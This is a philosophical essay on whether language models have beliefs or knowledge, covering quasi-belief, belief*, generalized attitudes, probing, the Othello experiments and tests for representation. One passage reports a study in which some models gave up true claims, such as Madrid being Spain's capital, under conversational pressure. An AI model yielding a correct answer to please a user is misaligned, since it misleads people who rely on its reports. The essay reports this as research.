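# Stipulating "belief" and "knowledge" for language models: the changing-the-subject objection and the search for an explanatory kind

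## Information inside language models, and the words "belief" and "knowledge"

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the words "The capital of France is", a capable model reliably produces "Paris". No engineer wrote that answer into the program and the user did not supply it, so some internal state must account for it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what to call that state. Some define "belief" or "knowledge" broadly enough to include it, or coin a modified version of the word. Critics reply that a new definition changes the subject, because people who ask whether a machine believes anything are using the word in its existing sense, and the new definition does not answer their question. The dispute draws on the engineering of neural networks and on much older philosophical work about what belief is and what a definition can achieve.

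### From text to a next word

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe the steps in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* The program first converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers. At this stage the list for "is" contains no information about France. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a small network then transforms the result. By the last layer, the list at the position of "is" reflects the whole phrase, and the program uses it to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, high for "Paris" and tiny for "aardvark". The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

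How each layer changes the numbers it receives depends on the weights, the adjustable strengths of the network's connections. Training sets these weights in two stages, which Millière and Buckner (2026) describe in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. During pretraining, an optimisation procedure runs the network over an enormous amount of text and slightly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Posttraining then adjusts the same weights using sample conversations and rankings in which people favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

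A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Its activations are the numbers that arise in its layers as it processes a particular text, and a different text produces a different pattern. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this to the philosophical distinction between dispositional and occurrent attitudes. A sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, while a judgement someone is making at this moment is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations would encode occurrent ones.

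An instance is one run of a model with a particular text in its context. A popular model runs as many instances at once, all with the same weights but each with its own activity. Suppose one instance's context opens with a novel in which the French government has moved permanently to Bordeaux. That instance may well give "Bordeaux" as the capital, while the others still give "Paris". So "What does the model believe about the French capital?" has no definite subject until someone specifies the weights or an instance. The boundaries of an instance can also be unclear, because a company may send successive messages in one conversation to different machines. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes users to be interacting with a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory, rather than with the abstract model or any piece of hardware. Keeling and Street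 (2026) discuss the philosopher Jonathan Birch's contrary view that no single minded thing can lie behind a conversation spread over several runs. Both sides are arguing about what would hold the beliefs, but not about what would make a state a belief.

Truth plays no direct part in pretraining, so Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns against equating a model's word predictions with knowledge. In his view, someone who prompts a bare model with "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human text. He distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Likewise, "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but the phrase doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy"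 to infer that a trained model only predicts tokens because pretraining rewards next-token prediction. They seem right, but we still have to examine the network to find out whether training on text has left it with states that track facts about the world.

### What it is to carry information

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition, as Goldstein and Levinstein report it, a state carries the information that *p* if the probability of *p* is 1 given the state and suitable background conditions. Almost nothing in a neural network would meet this definition. Other theorists require only that the state raise the probability of *p*, and a looser definition like this suits language models better. An information-carrying state is an internal state whose occurrence changes the probability that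 something in the world is so.

Researchers look for such states with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activity as its only input and learns to predict some property of what the model is processing, for instance whether a statement is true. Take a probe that outputs "true" for 95% of true statements and for 5% of false ones, and test it on a collection in which half the statements are true. Before anyone consults the probe, the uncertainty about a given statement is that of a fair coin, which is 1 bit. If the probe outputs "true", the probability that the statement is true rises from 0.5 to

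(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95.

The uncertainty that remains is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits,

and an output of "false" leaves the same remainder. The probe's output therefore carries 1 − 0.286, or about 0.71 bits, out of a possible 1. A perfect probe would carry the full bit and a coin toss would carry none.

This number depends on the collection of statements as well as on the model. If 90% of the statements were true, there would be only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to remove, and the same probe would remove about 0.30 bits. The number is also a lower bound on the information the activity carries, because the probe's only input is that activity and a better probe might extract more.

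A network can also contain information that it does not use. Millière and Buckner therefore separate an information condition, which probes can test, from a use condition, which requires the state to guide later processing, so that altering it alters the output in a way that fits its supposed content. A much-discussed experiment tested both conditions. Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. As Goldstein and Levinstein recount, probes on the model's activity could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. The probes might still have computed the board from a record of the moves, so researchers edited the activity directly to "flip" a square, and the model's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. This is good evidence of a state that carries information and guides output,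 though a board game is a far smaller domain than the real world, with facts such as Paris being a capital.

Nobody thinks that carrying information is enough for knowledge. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give the example of tracks in the snow. A person can learn from them which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know anything. The same is true of a dictionary, and Shanahan makes the same point about encyclopedias. The Othello states differ from the tracks because the system that contains them uses them. But being used may not be enough to make a state a belief. Hofweber and colleagues note that imagining is also a representational state, yet someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. What else a state needs to count as a belief depends on what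 belief is.

### Three theories of belief

Philosophers use "belief" for something ordinary, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. It is a propositional attitude, a state directed at something that can be true or false. Other propositional attitudes include desire, supposition and credence, which is a degree of belief from 0 to 1. On nearly every account, knowledge is true belief that meets some further condition, such as being well supported, so a theory of belief supplies much of a theory of knowledge. Three theories of belief matter most for language models, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) sets out each.

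According to representationalism, to believe *p* is to have an internal representation of *p* that plays a certain causal role. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for days, then sees a video about molluscs and tells his daughter the fact. Something stored in Kai's head caused the remark. The representation must be available for inference and planning, not merely stored. Dretske's version starts from systems whose function is to track features of the world, such as the magnets that steer certain marine bacteria away from oxygen-rich water. Dretske held that bacteria lack beliefs because belief requires an integrated set of such systems, shaped partly by learning. He regarded the question of exactly how rich the set must be as a terminological dispute about where to draw a boundary. A representationalist can tell little about a model from the word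 "Paris" on the screen, and has to find the state that produced the word and see what else that state does.

Dispositionalists care less about internal structure. On their theory, to believe *p* is to have a certain pattern of dispositions to act, reason and feel. The encyclopedia's example is Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who settles in the United States, practises tax law and follows football. It seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on in his head. Early dispositionalists tried to define belief by outward behaviour alone, but people with the same belief can behave differently. Someone who expects rain may not take an umbrella if they don't mind getting wet, and a Muscovite who thought Stalin's purges wrong in 1937 had good reason to hide it. Later versions of the theory therefore include private dispositions, such as a readiness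 to feel surprise on learning that *p* is false. This makes the theory harder to apply to language models. A model might have much of the outward pattern and none of the feelings, in which case the theory gives no clear answer about whether it believes *p*. One way to avoid this problem is to use Eric Schwitzgebel's term belief*, which covers only the behavioural and cognitive side of belief.

Interpretivism ("interpretationism" in some authors) is the theory that to believe *p* is to be a system whose behaviour is well explained by ascribing that belief. If Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, predicting all this from physics would be hopeless, but anyone who credits her with the belief that a hurricane may be coming, and with some obvious desires, can easily see the pattern. For Daniel Dennett, embodying such a pattern is all there is to having the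 belief. He accepted that a sophisticated enough chess program would then have beliefs too. But a single sentence completed by a language model shows little of such a pattern, and rote memory of a common phrase explains it just as well. The case for ascribing a belief about Paris gets stronger if the model also directs a traveller who asks for the French capital to Paris, and objects when someone places the French parliament in Lyon. Chalmers uses the interpretivist's test to define "quasi-belief", but without the claim that whatever passes it really believes.

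### Reporting a meaning, laying one down, and improving one

Each theory is meant to describe what belief already is. A definition of "belief" for language models may have a different aim, and what counts as an objection to it depends on that aim. *Definitions* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes the relevant cases.

A descriptive definition reports how people use a word, so a mismatch with usage counts against it. A stipulative definition sets what a word will mean from now on and isn't meant to match earlier usage. If someone stipulates that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then raimexes are rational, and no discovery could show otherwise. But the stipulation gives no reason to think that any raimexes exist.

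Explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term, lies in between. It replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that keeps the central uses of the word and stipulates the rest. The standard example comes from set theory, where mathematicians define the ordered pair ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ as the set {{*x*}, {*x*, *y*}}. They need two pairs to be identical exactly when their first members are identical and their second members are too, and the definition guarantees this. It also makes *x* a member of a member of the pair, which nobody had in mind beforehand, but mathematicians don't mind because the definition does what they need.

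The sentence "a system believes *p* if it has an internal state that carries the information that *p* and guides what it writes" can be read as a report of English usage, a stipulation, or an explication. As a report, it faces an immediate objection, because many competent speakers deny that a text-completing program believes anything. As a stipulation, it can't be refuted, so it also can't show that those speakers were wrong. As an explication, its success depends on whether the new concept serves enough of the old one's purposes, and people can disagree about what those purposes were.

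People proposed defining mental words for machines, and worried about doing so, before language models existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) refused to settle "Can machines think?" by common usage, because that would leave the answer to an opinion poll. He asked instead whether a machine could do well in a game of imitating a human in written conversation, and conceded that people would disagree about whether this substitution was appropriate. He also predicted that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Such a change would affect what a descriptive definition has to report, but it would not show that machines had met the earlier standard.

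McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, went further and asked for definitions. He proposed that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs. For a machine of known structure, one can write down a predicate *B*(*s*, *p*), meaning that the machine believes the sentence *p* when it is in state *s*. McCarthy doubted that any single predicate could work for all machines, so he looked for criteria that would make a given *B* a good notion of belief for a given machine in a given world. He considered *B* good if the beliefs it ascribes agree with our ideas of what the machine would believe, so the ordinary concept of belief is still the standard for judging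 the new one.

When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", we can ask whether we may define "belief" to cover the state behind the completion. We can also ask whether that state belongs to a useful category, one whose members are alike enough that what researchers learn from some of them holds for others. The definition is easy to allow, but allowing it doesn't show that the category is useful. Even if the category is useful, people could still disagree about whether to call it "belief".

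## A new term by stipulation: quasi-belief, belief* and generalized attitudes

People who disagree about whether to call a state "belief" can still study it together if they use another word. Suppose a programmer is using a language model to help write software for Windows, and suspects that the model is writing it for Linux. The two operating systems need different library functions, so the functions the model uses will depend on which system it treats as the target. A colleague may be right to object that language models have no beliefs, but the programmer still needs to know which functions to expect. If the programmer asks what the model "quasi-believes", the colleague can help to answer without giving up any view about minds.

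Using a distinct term such as "quasi-belief" also avoids the charge of changing the subject, because someone who says that models have quasi-beliefs makes no claim about belief.

### Quasi-belief

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers notes that people easily interpret language models as having beliefs and desires. When a model helps him with a puzzle, it is natural to interpret it as wanting to solve the puzzle and believing that its answer is the solution. Interpretivism holds that being interpretable in this way is enough for having the attitudes, but Chalmers concedes that most philosophers reject it. He therefore keeps the interpretivist's definition without claiming that it defines belief. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something believing *p*, according to an appropriate interpretation scheme. He defines quasi-desire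 in the same way.

Write *I*(*s*, *p*) for "system *s* is interpretable in this way as believing *p*", *B*(*s*, *p*) for "*s* believes *p*" and *Q*(*s*, *p*) for "*s* quasi-believes *p*". Interpretivism is the theory that

*B*(*s*, *p*) if and only if *I*(*s*, *p*),

and it could be false. A system that was interpretable as believing *p* but didn't believe it would refute the theory. The stipulation is

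*Q*(*s*, *p*) =def *I*(*s*, *p*),

and no example could refute that. What can still be false is the claim that some particular model quasi-believes some particular thing, because that depends on how the model behaves. Getting from *Q* to *B* takes interpretivism, or some other theory of belief, as an extra premise. An interpretivist will supply it immediately and a representationalist will want to look inside the model first, but they can agree about *Q*.

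The definition leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a belief, though the prefix can suggest that it isn't. People are interpretable as having beliefs, so they have quasi-beliefs too, and theirs are also beliefs. The claim that models have "only" quasi-beliefs goes beyond the definition and needs its own argument.

Chalmers expects quasi-beliefs to explain behaviour much as beliefs do. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, and quasi-desires to be as helpful as possible, then other things being equal it will give that solution. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious, agree that such attributions are useful for prediction and explanation. They add that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has beliefs or only behaves as if it does, and that language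 models call for special caution because they acquired their humanlike behaviour by training on what humans produce. An animal that acts as if it is in pain, by contrast, didn't learn to do so by imitating creatures in pain. This difference weakens the inference from *Q* to *B* but leaves *Q* unaffected, since a pattern learned by imitation can be as regular as any other.

Congdon (2025) objects in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that the pattern often isn't regular enough. If a user tells a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs invert at once, and a state that a single prompt can reverse looks to Congdon more like a prediction about the context than a psychological state. Chalmers accepts that models are inconsistent in some domains and says they lack quasi-beliefs there. Interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour to get started, and he thinks current models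 have a fairly large one. He also ties the quasi-believer to a thread of conversation, so two conversations with the same model can involve opposite quasi-beliefs without contradiction. That doesn't help when the villain prompt arrives partway through a thread. The interpreter then has to decide whether the system has changed its view or is playing a part, and could look at, for example, what it writes after the user ends the role-play.

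### Generalized attitudes

Quasi-belief depends on behaviour alone. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers wants terms that also draw on what researchers can find inside a system. Interpretability means explaining what AI systems do in terms that people can understand, and he argues that it needs to identify propositional attitudes as well as concepts. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could both be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" and in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to identify the system's attitude to a proposition, because it might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

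"Belief" and "desire" may be poor categories for this work. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland regard them as crude terms from folk psychology, the everyday theory people use to explain one another, and Chalmers allows that AI may need something more precise. He describes the task as conceptual engineering, in which researchers would design new categories of attitude and refine them over time. He calls these categories generalized propositional attitudes. Some might have no everyday name. Others might have an object that doesn't resemble a sentence, like a mouse's map-like representation of its surroundings, which can still be right or wrong.

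None of these attitudes requires a mind. Chalmers finds it plausible that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal, even though it may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense. He admits that defining the exact conditions for each attitude will take work. So his proposal is a research programme built around a stipulation, and it is much less definite than the one-line definition of quasi-belief.

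The two proposals also let an interpreter use different evidence. In the 1970s the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could work out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone. David Lewis posed the same problem but allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the stranger. Quasi-belief follows Davidson. Chalmers adapts Lewis's version for generalized attitudes. He starts from computational facts, which for a neural network include its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

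Such a log may be useful even though the program's operations can all be inspected. Chalmers concedes that an account of the algorithm will often predict better, but it may be too long for a person to follow, may not explain why the system did what it did, and may miss generalisations. He keeps one principle from ordinary psychology, that a system that desires something tends to do what it believes will bring that thing about. He thinks this principle is plausibly part of what believing and desiring are, so a state that played no part in any such pattern would have a weak claim to be even a generalized belief.

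Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that interpretability should be grounded in behaviour because the methods that match internal representations and circuits to folk-psychological categories are too fragile. If they are right, quasi-belief has the advantage of ignoring internal mechanisms, and a thought log would be credible only if it predicted what the system does.

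### Five conditions for belief*

Unlike those two proposals, Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* lists what a system needs to qualify. On his version of dispositionalism, something with no conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. He expects experts to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, and people will need to describe those systems in the meantime, so he defines belief* without reference to experience. A system has belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, plus cognitive dispositions (such as a disposition to draw an inference) that can be characterised in terms of networks of behavioural dispositions.

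He lists five conditions for a language model, and his examples are the belief* that Paris is the capital of France and the belief* that cobalt is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The cobalt example was unstable when he wrote. On 11 March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent Anthropic model, which element is two to the right of manganese. The model first answered iron, explaining that manganese is number 25, so the element must be number 27, "which is iron". It then listed manganese as 25, iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt.

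| Condition for believing* *p* | Paris is the capital of France | Cobalt is two to the right of manganese (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asked directly about *p*, the model consistently outputs *p* or something similar. | It answers "Paris" however the user words the question. | It was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. |
| 2. It frequently outputs *p* when *p* is relevant to something else it is writing. | It puts Paris down for France when it plans a tour of European capitals. | It needed the name of element 27 for its explanation and wrote "iron". |
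| 3. It rarely denies *p*, writes what would read as a claim of ignorance about *p*, or denies what plainly follows from *p*. | It rarely names Lyon or says that it doesn't know. | It gave iron as the answer twice before it gave cobalt. |
| 4. When *p* and its other beliefs* plainly imply *q*, and *q* matters to the text ahead, it commonly outputs *q* or enters a state that makes *q* easier to output later. | Given that the Louvre is in Paris, it places the Louvre in the French capital. | It counted correctly from 25 to 27 but reached the right element only after listing all three. |
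| 5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against *p* appears. | It gives the same answer in the next conversation. | It changed its answer within one reply, with no new evidence. |

Schwitzgebel reported another failure from the same period. When he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes chose waffles, sometimes chose eggs, and sometimes declined to choose until he pressed it. Newer models have since replaced both of the models he tested, so his examples illustrate how a system can fall short of belief* but are little evidence of what current systems can do.

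He thought models already did well enough on Paris. For widely shared knowledge, he found their answers very stable and their use of inferential connections excellent, and he pointed out that human believers aren't perfectly consistent either. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) gives some reason for caution about the fifth condition. When models from October 2025 and February 2026 were put under pressure without specific counterevidence, some gave up the claim that Madrid is the capital of Spain, though the newer models tended to hold out longer. The study looked for conversations that would have this effect, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary conversation would, and "fairly stable" allows for some failures.

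Schwitzgebel rejects any sharp cut-off for how many failures belief* allows and says that an ascription need only be good enough for the ascriber's purposes. A model that names the right capital in every normal conversation is reliable enough for a traveller, but not for someone designing a system to resist manipulation. This flexibility suits everyday talk but is awkward for research, because two laboratories with different purposes could examine the same model and reach opposite verdicts. They would have to agree on thresholds before comparing results.

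### Is the definition too cheap?

Chalmers himself says that quasi-beliefs are easy to have. A Roomba robot vacuum has them if it carries a map, since we can interpret it as believing that the flat has a certain layout and as wanting to cover the floor. Congdon thinks the term loses most of its interest as a result. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that largely turned users' statements back into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to learn more about its users. But the difference between ELIZA and a modern language model doesn't feel to him like a matter of degree, and a word that covers both seems uninformative about either.

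Interpretivists have dealt with this objection before, because it also applies to their theory of belief. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Dennett answers that interpretability counts only when ascribing beliefs and desires explains a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) gives a similar rough test, which requires the ascription to provide a sufficiently simpler explanation and to make accurate enough predictions across a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise.

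A thermostat does badly on this test because "it turns the heating on below 70 degrees" is as short as any account of its beliefs and desires and predicts just as much. ELIZA does badly because its behavior doesn't fit the desires we might ascribe to it. If it wanted to know about a user's mother, it would notice when the user contradicted an earlier remark about her, but it doesn't. A description of its keyword rules predicts its replies far better. No rule of comparable length predicts what a language model will write about France, but ascribing a belief about Paris to the model predicts its translations, travel plans and quiz answers.

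The Roomba is harder to exclude. If someone moves the sofa, we can predict that the machine will steer around the sofa's old position by ascribing to it an outdated belief about the room. This is a small but real gain over describing its motors. *AI Wellbeing* reaches a similar conclusion about belief itself: many of the theories that attribute beliefs to language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) also attribute them to simpler systems that don't produce language.

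The other reply is to accept that a Roomba has quasi-beliefs and argue that this does no harm. The claim that a system has quasi-beliefs is then not very informative, and nobody should treat having them as an achievement or infer anything about moral status from it. But it can still be very informative to say *which* quasi-beliefs a system has. A Roomba has a few, all about floors, while a language model has an enormous number, on every subject, and many of them bear on one another. Anyone who wants a more demanding term can use belief*, since ELIZA fails its first condition. The criticism therefore works against broad claims that use the word "quasi-belief" but doesn't affect the programmer's question about Linux.

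### Leaning on the ordinary word

To apply the definition of quasi-belief, an interpreter has to know how something that believed *p* would behave. The definition isn't circular, because it uses "believe" to define a different word, but problems with "believe" carry over to "quasi-belief". If two people disagree about whether a real believer could abandon a well-known fact to please a friend, they will also disagree about whether a model that does so had the quasi-belief.

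Another, more practical worry is that the comparison with a human believer invites people to extrapolate. Someone who hears that a model quasi-believes *p* will expect it to do the other things that a person who believed *p* would do, but the model may do some of them perfectly and others not at all. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, just as a person with that belief would, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Someone told only that the model quasi-believed the tower was in Rome wouldn't have expected that failure.

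Belief* is less open to this objection because Schwitzgebel lists what the system has to do, but his third condition depends on how we would naturally interpret a text if a human had written it, and two of the conditions mention the system's other beliefs*. He can answer the second point with a technique from David Lewis, which in principle involves writing out all the conditions together and replacing every mental term with a variable. A miniature version might be: there are states *x* and *y* such that *x* leads the system to output "Paris" when someone asks for the French capital, *y* leads it to output "Paris" when someone asks where the Louvre is, and *x* and *y* together lead it to output "yes" when someone asks whether the Louvre is in the French capital. This defines both states by their place in the pattern, without using a word for belief. A realistic version would be far too long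 to write, but the miniature shows that the conditions can mention other beliefs* without making the definition circular.

The remaining dependence on human interpretation seems acceptable for a term meant to let people use skills they already have to predict a system. But it could lead researchers to overlook states with no human counterpart. Generalized attitudes are better suited to covering those states, but do not yet have finished definitions.

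### Believing something and believing what implies it

Chalmers notes that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes, dispositionally, *p*-or-*q* for every *q*. For example, a system that believes that Paris is the capital of France would also believe that either Paris is the capital of France or snails can fly. No log could list all these beliefs. He suggests that a log could cover only occurrent attitudes, cover only the most significant ones, or answer queries instead of printing a list.

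Those measures keep the log short, but they don't answer a deeper objection, that this way of counting beliefs groups different mechanisms together. Imagine two networks that both answer "yes" when asked whether the capital of France is Paris or Lyon. One looks up the capital and then applies a general procedure for "or". The other has stored the answer to that question separately. Their dispositions to answer are the same, so they have the same quasi-beliefs and the same beliefs*. Suppose an engineer edits both networks so that they give Marseille as the capital. The first should begin to answer "no" to the question about Paris or Lyon, but the second may go on answering "yes". A researcher who knew only what each network believed* would have no reason to expect the difference.

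The number of steps needed to derive a consequence also matters. The rules of arithmetic imply the product of any two hundred-digit numbers, but nobody who accepts the rules believes the product before working it out. Schwitzgebel excludes such cases with the word "straightforwardly", which limits the relevant consequences to easy ones. One could make the limit exact by counting a consequence only if the system can reach it within a fixed amount of computation. But any particular limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and the two networks in the example might both fall within it.

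Chalmers could reply better by using two extensions he proposes for the thought log. "Reason logging" would record which earlier attitudes led to a later one, and "mechanism logging" would record the internal mechanisms responsible for each. Together they would show that one network derives its answer and the other retrieves it. But anyone who adds them is no longer defining attitudes by behaviour alone, because the definition now includes conditions on internal representations. The behavioural definition may be enough for someone who only reads a model's output, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to correct a mistake in the model's weights.

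### If speakers drop the asterisk

Schwitzgebel doubts that his notation will last. An asterisk is hard to pronounce, and he thinks people will find it practically impossible to avoid talk of belief once they share rooms with robots. He imagines a nurse's assistant robot that fetches pills. Staff who want to know whether it will go straight to the right drawer or have to search can most easily ask whether it knows where the pills are. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away and it goes to the old drawer, the staff will naturally say that it thought they were still there. A sophisticated enough robot will also ask whether somebody moved them, and start a search or call for help. He predicts that people will stretch the old words to cover such cases until the new use seems literal and asking whether the robot "really" believes anything sounds like a philosopher's quibble.

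This is a prediction about language. Schwitzgebel thinks that in present English such a robot would be at best a borderline believer, though clearly a believer*. If "belief" comes to mean what "belief*" means now, the robot will count as a believer, but this won't show that it met the earlier standard, and the same goes for the change of usage that Turing predicted. People will presumably still care whether robots are conscious, and Schwitzgebel says they will need other words to ask.

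Confusion is more likely during the change, while people use both senses. Suppose a companion robot meets all the conditions for believing* that its owner's birthday is 17 March. The owner takes "believes" in the ordinary sense and concludes that the robot has been looking forward to the day as a friend might. That conclusion assumes the robot has an inner life, which belief* is defined not to require. "Quasi-belief" can mislead people the other way if they hear it as "fake belief" and take a neutral term as a denial that the system really believes anything.

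Schwitzgebel's own account of why we ascribe beliefs suggests that the change would also make belief ascriptions to people less informative. We want to know what our friends would do, but also what they inwardly think and feel, and he considers our interest in their inner lives too important to leave out of the concept. If "belief" came to cover only behaviour and the inferences behind it, we could still say that a friend believes our new coat is hideous, but we would have to add more to convey that she winces inwardly when she sees it.

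## Defining belief by what an internal state does

An engineer who wants to correct a model's mistake about the French capital has to know which internal state to change, so some philosophers and researchers define belief in terms of internal states. Representationalists already think beliefs are internal states. Anyone else can accept the definition as a stipulation and judge it by whether it helps people explain and correct what models write. Either way, the definition has to specify what a state must do to count as a belief.

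### Why carrying information is not enough

The rings in a tree's trunk carry information about its age, but the tree believes nothing, just as snow with tracks in it knows nothing. Information of this sort also runs in both directions, as Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out. The subtraction that gave the probe its 0.71 bits has the general form

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

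where *H* stands for uncertainty and the bar means "given", and swapping *X* and *Y* gives the same number. The tree's age therefore carries exactly as much information about its rings as the rings carry about its age. Belief isn't like that. A belief about Paris is about Paris, but Paris isn't about the belief.

False belief is harder to explain. On Dretske's strict definition, a state can carry the information that *p* only if *p* is true, so if believing *p* were simply being in such a state, nobody could believe anything false. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Dretske avoided this result by holding that a state represents *p* if it carries the information that *p* at the end of a period of learning. Afterwards the state can occur when *p* is false, and it is then a false belief. But it is hard to find a point in a language model's training when its states meet this condition, because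 the model still makes many mistakes when training ends.

The looser definition requires a state only to raise the probability of *p*, so the state can occur when *p* is false, but the definition doesn't explain why that would be a mistake. A tree can grow two rings in one year if a drought interrupts its summer growth, and a forester who counts both will overestimate its age. The error is the forester's, because no process in the tree used the extra ring as a record of another year. Likewise, if a probe gives a wrong reading of a model's activity, the error may be only the researcher's. The model itself can be wrong only if some part of it relies on the state.

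### Ramsey's challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey makes a closely related demand, which he calls the "job description challenge". He argues that anyone who calls a physical state a representation has to explain how it functions as one in the system that contains it. He recalls that when he asked, as a graduate student in the 1980s, how the nodes of early neural networks were supposed to represent anything, people often shrugged and replied, "what else could they be doing?"

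Ramsey thinks these internal states could be acting as relays. On many theories, a state counts as a representation if it responds reliably to some stimulus and then causes something else. Akagi notes in *Representation Re-construed* that even the prey-detecting mechanism of a Venus flytrap meets that standard. But once we know that a touch sets off the mechanism and the mechanism closes the trap, we learn nothing more about the plant by adding that the mechanism represents prey. A review of Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* credits him with observing that we can almost always treat a system as representational but never strictly have to. The useful question is when doing so explains something we would otherwise miss.

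Ramsey illustrates the contrast with imaginary cars on an S-shaped track. In one car, a rod serves as a relay. When a wall pushes the rod inwards, it turns the steering wheel the opposite way, so the car veers away from the wall. Another car has a groove that works as a map, with the same shape as the track. As the car advances, a small rudder moves along the groove, and the rudder's angle sets the angle of the front wheels. Ramsey thought that the symbolic programs of older AI often contained something like the groove, and that theories based on neural networks mostly described mechanisms like the rod.

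Language models are neural networks, so his challenge applies to them directly. The network trained on Othello moves meets it fairly well. If the network had only memorised which moves follow which sequences, it would be a look-up table, and nobody would need to say it represents the board. Yetman discusses a version that researchers trained without a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. On ordinary test games, 99.98% of its moves were legal, compared with 99.99% for the version with full training. A look-up table couldn't do this, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't give the answer to 13 × 12. The experiments in which editing a square changed the network's next move are further evidence for a map of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that the network also relies on a patchwork of heuristics, so parts of it may still resemble the rod.

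### Tests for use and for error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three testable conditions for representation. A pattern of activity represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the activity could misrepresent the property. A successful probe establishes the first condition. Harding tests the other two by changing the activity and observing the output.

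To test for use, a researcher removes the information while leaving everything else alone. Let *h* be the activity, *g* a probe that gives probabilities for the property, and *a* the change the researcher makes. The change counts as a removal if

*H*(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > *H*(*g*(*h*)),

so that the probe is less certain than before. This has to hold for every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the way later layers read the activity, and probes for other properties should give almost the same results as before. The output must then get worse in the way one would expect. Suppose that a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If the researcher has removed the information that the subject is singular, the two verbs should become about equally likely. A switch to "was" would be a change in output, but it wouldn't show that the model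 had been using grammatical number.

The test for misrepresentation works in reverse, by correcting a state and checking whether performance improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If so, changing the state to mark "waltzes" as a noun should improve the judgement. Such an error would be a fact about BERT, because its later layers would process the word as a verb, whereas nothing in a tree treats an extra ring as a sign of an extra year.

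Yetman doesn't think that representation requires the possibility of misrepresentation. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they read it upside down, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets every other street wrong. The map's accuracy doesn't by itself explain success or failure, which also depends on how the driver uses the map. Yetman seems right about explanation, but he is defining representation in general, not belief, and a definition of belief has to allow for false beliefs.

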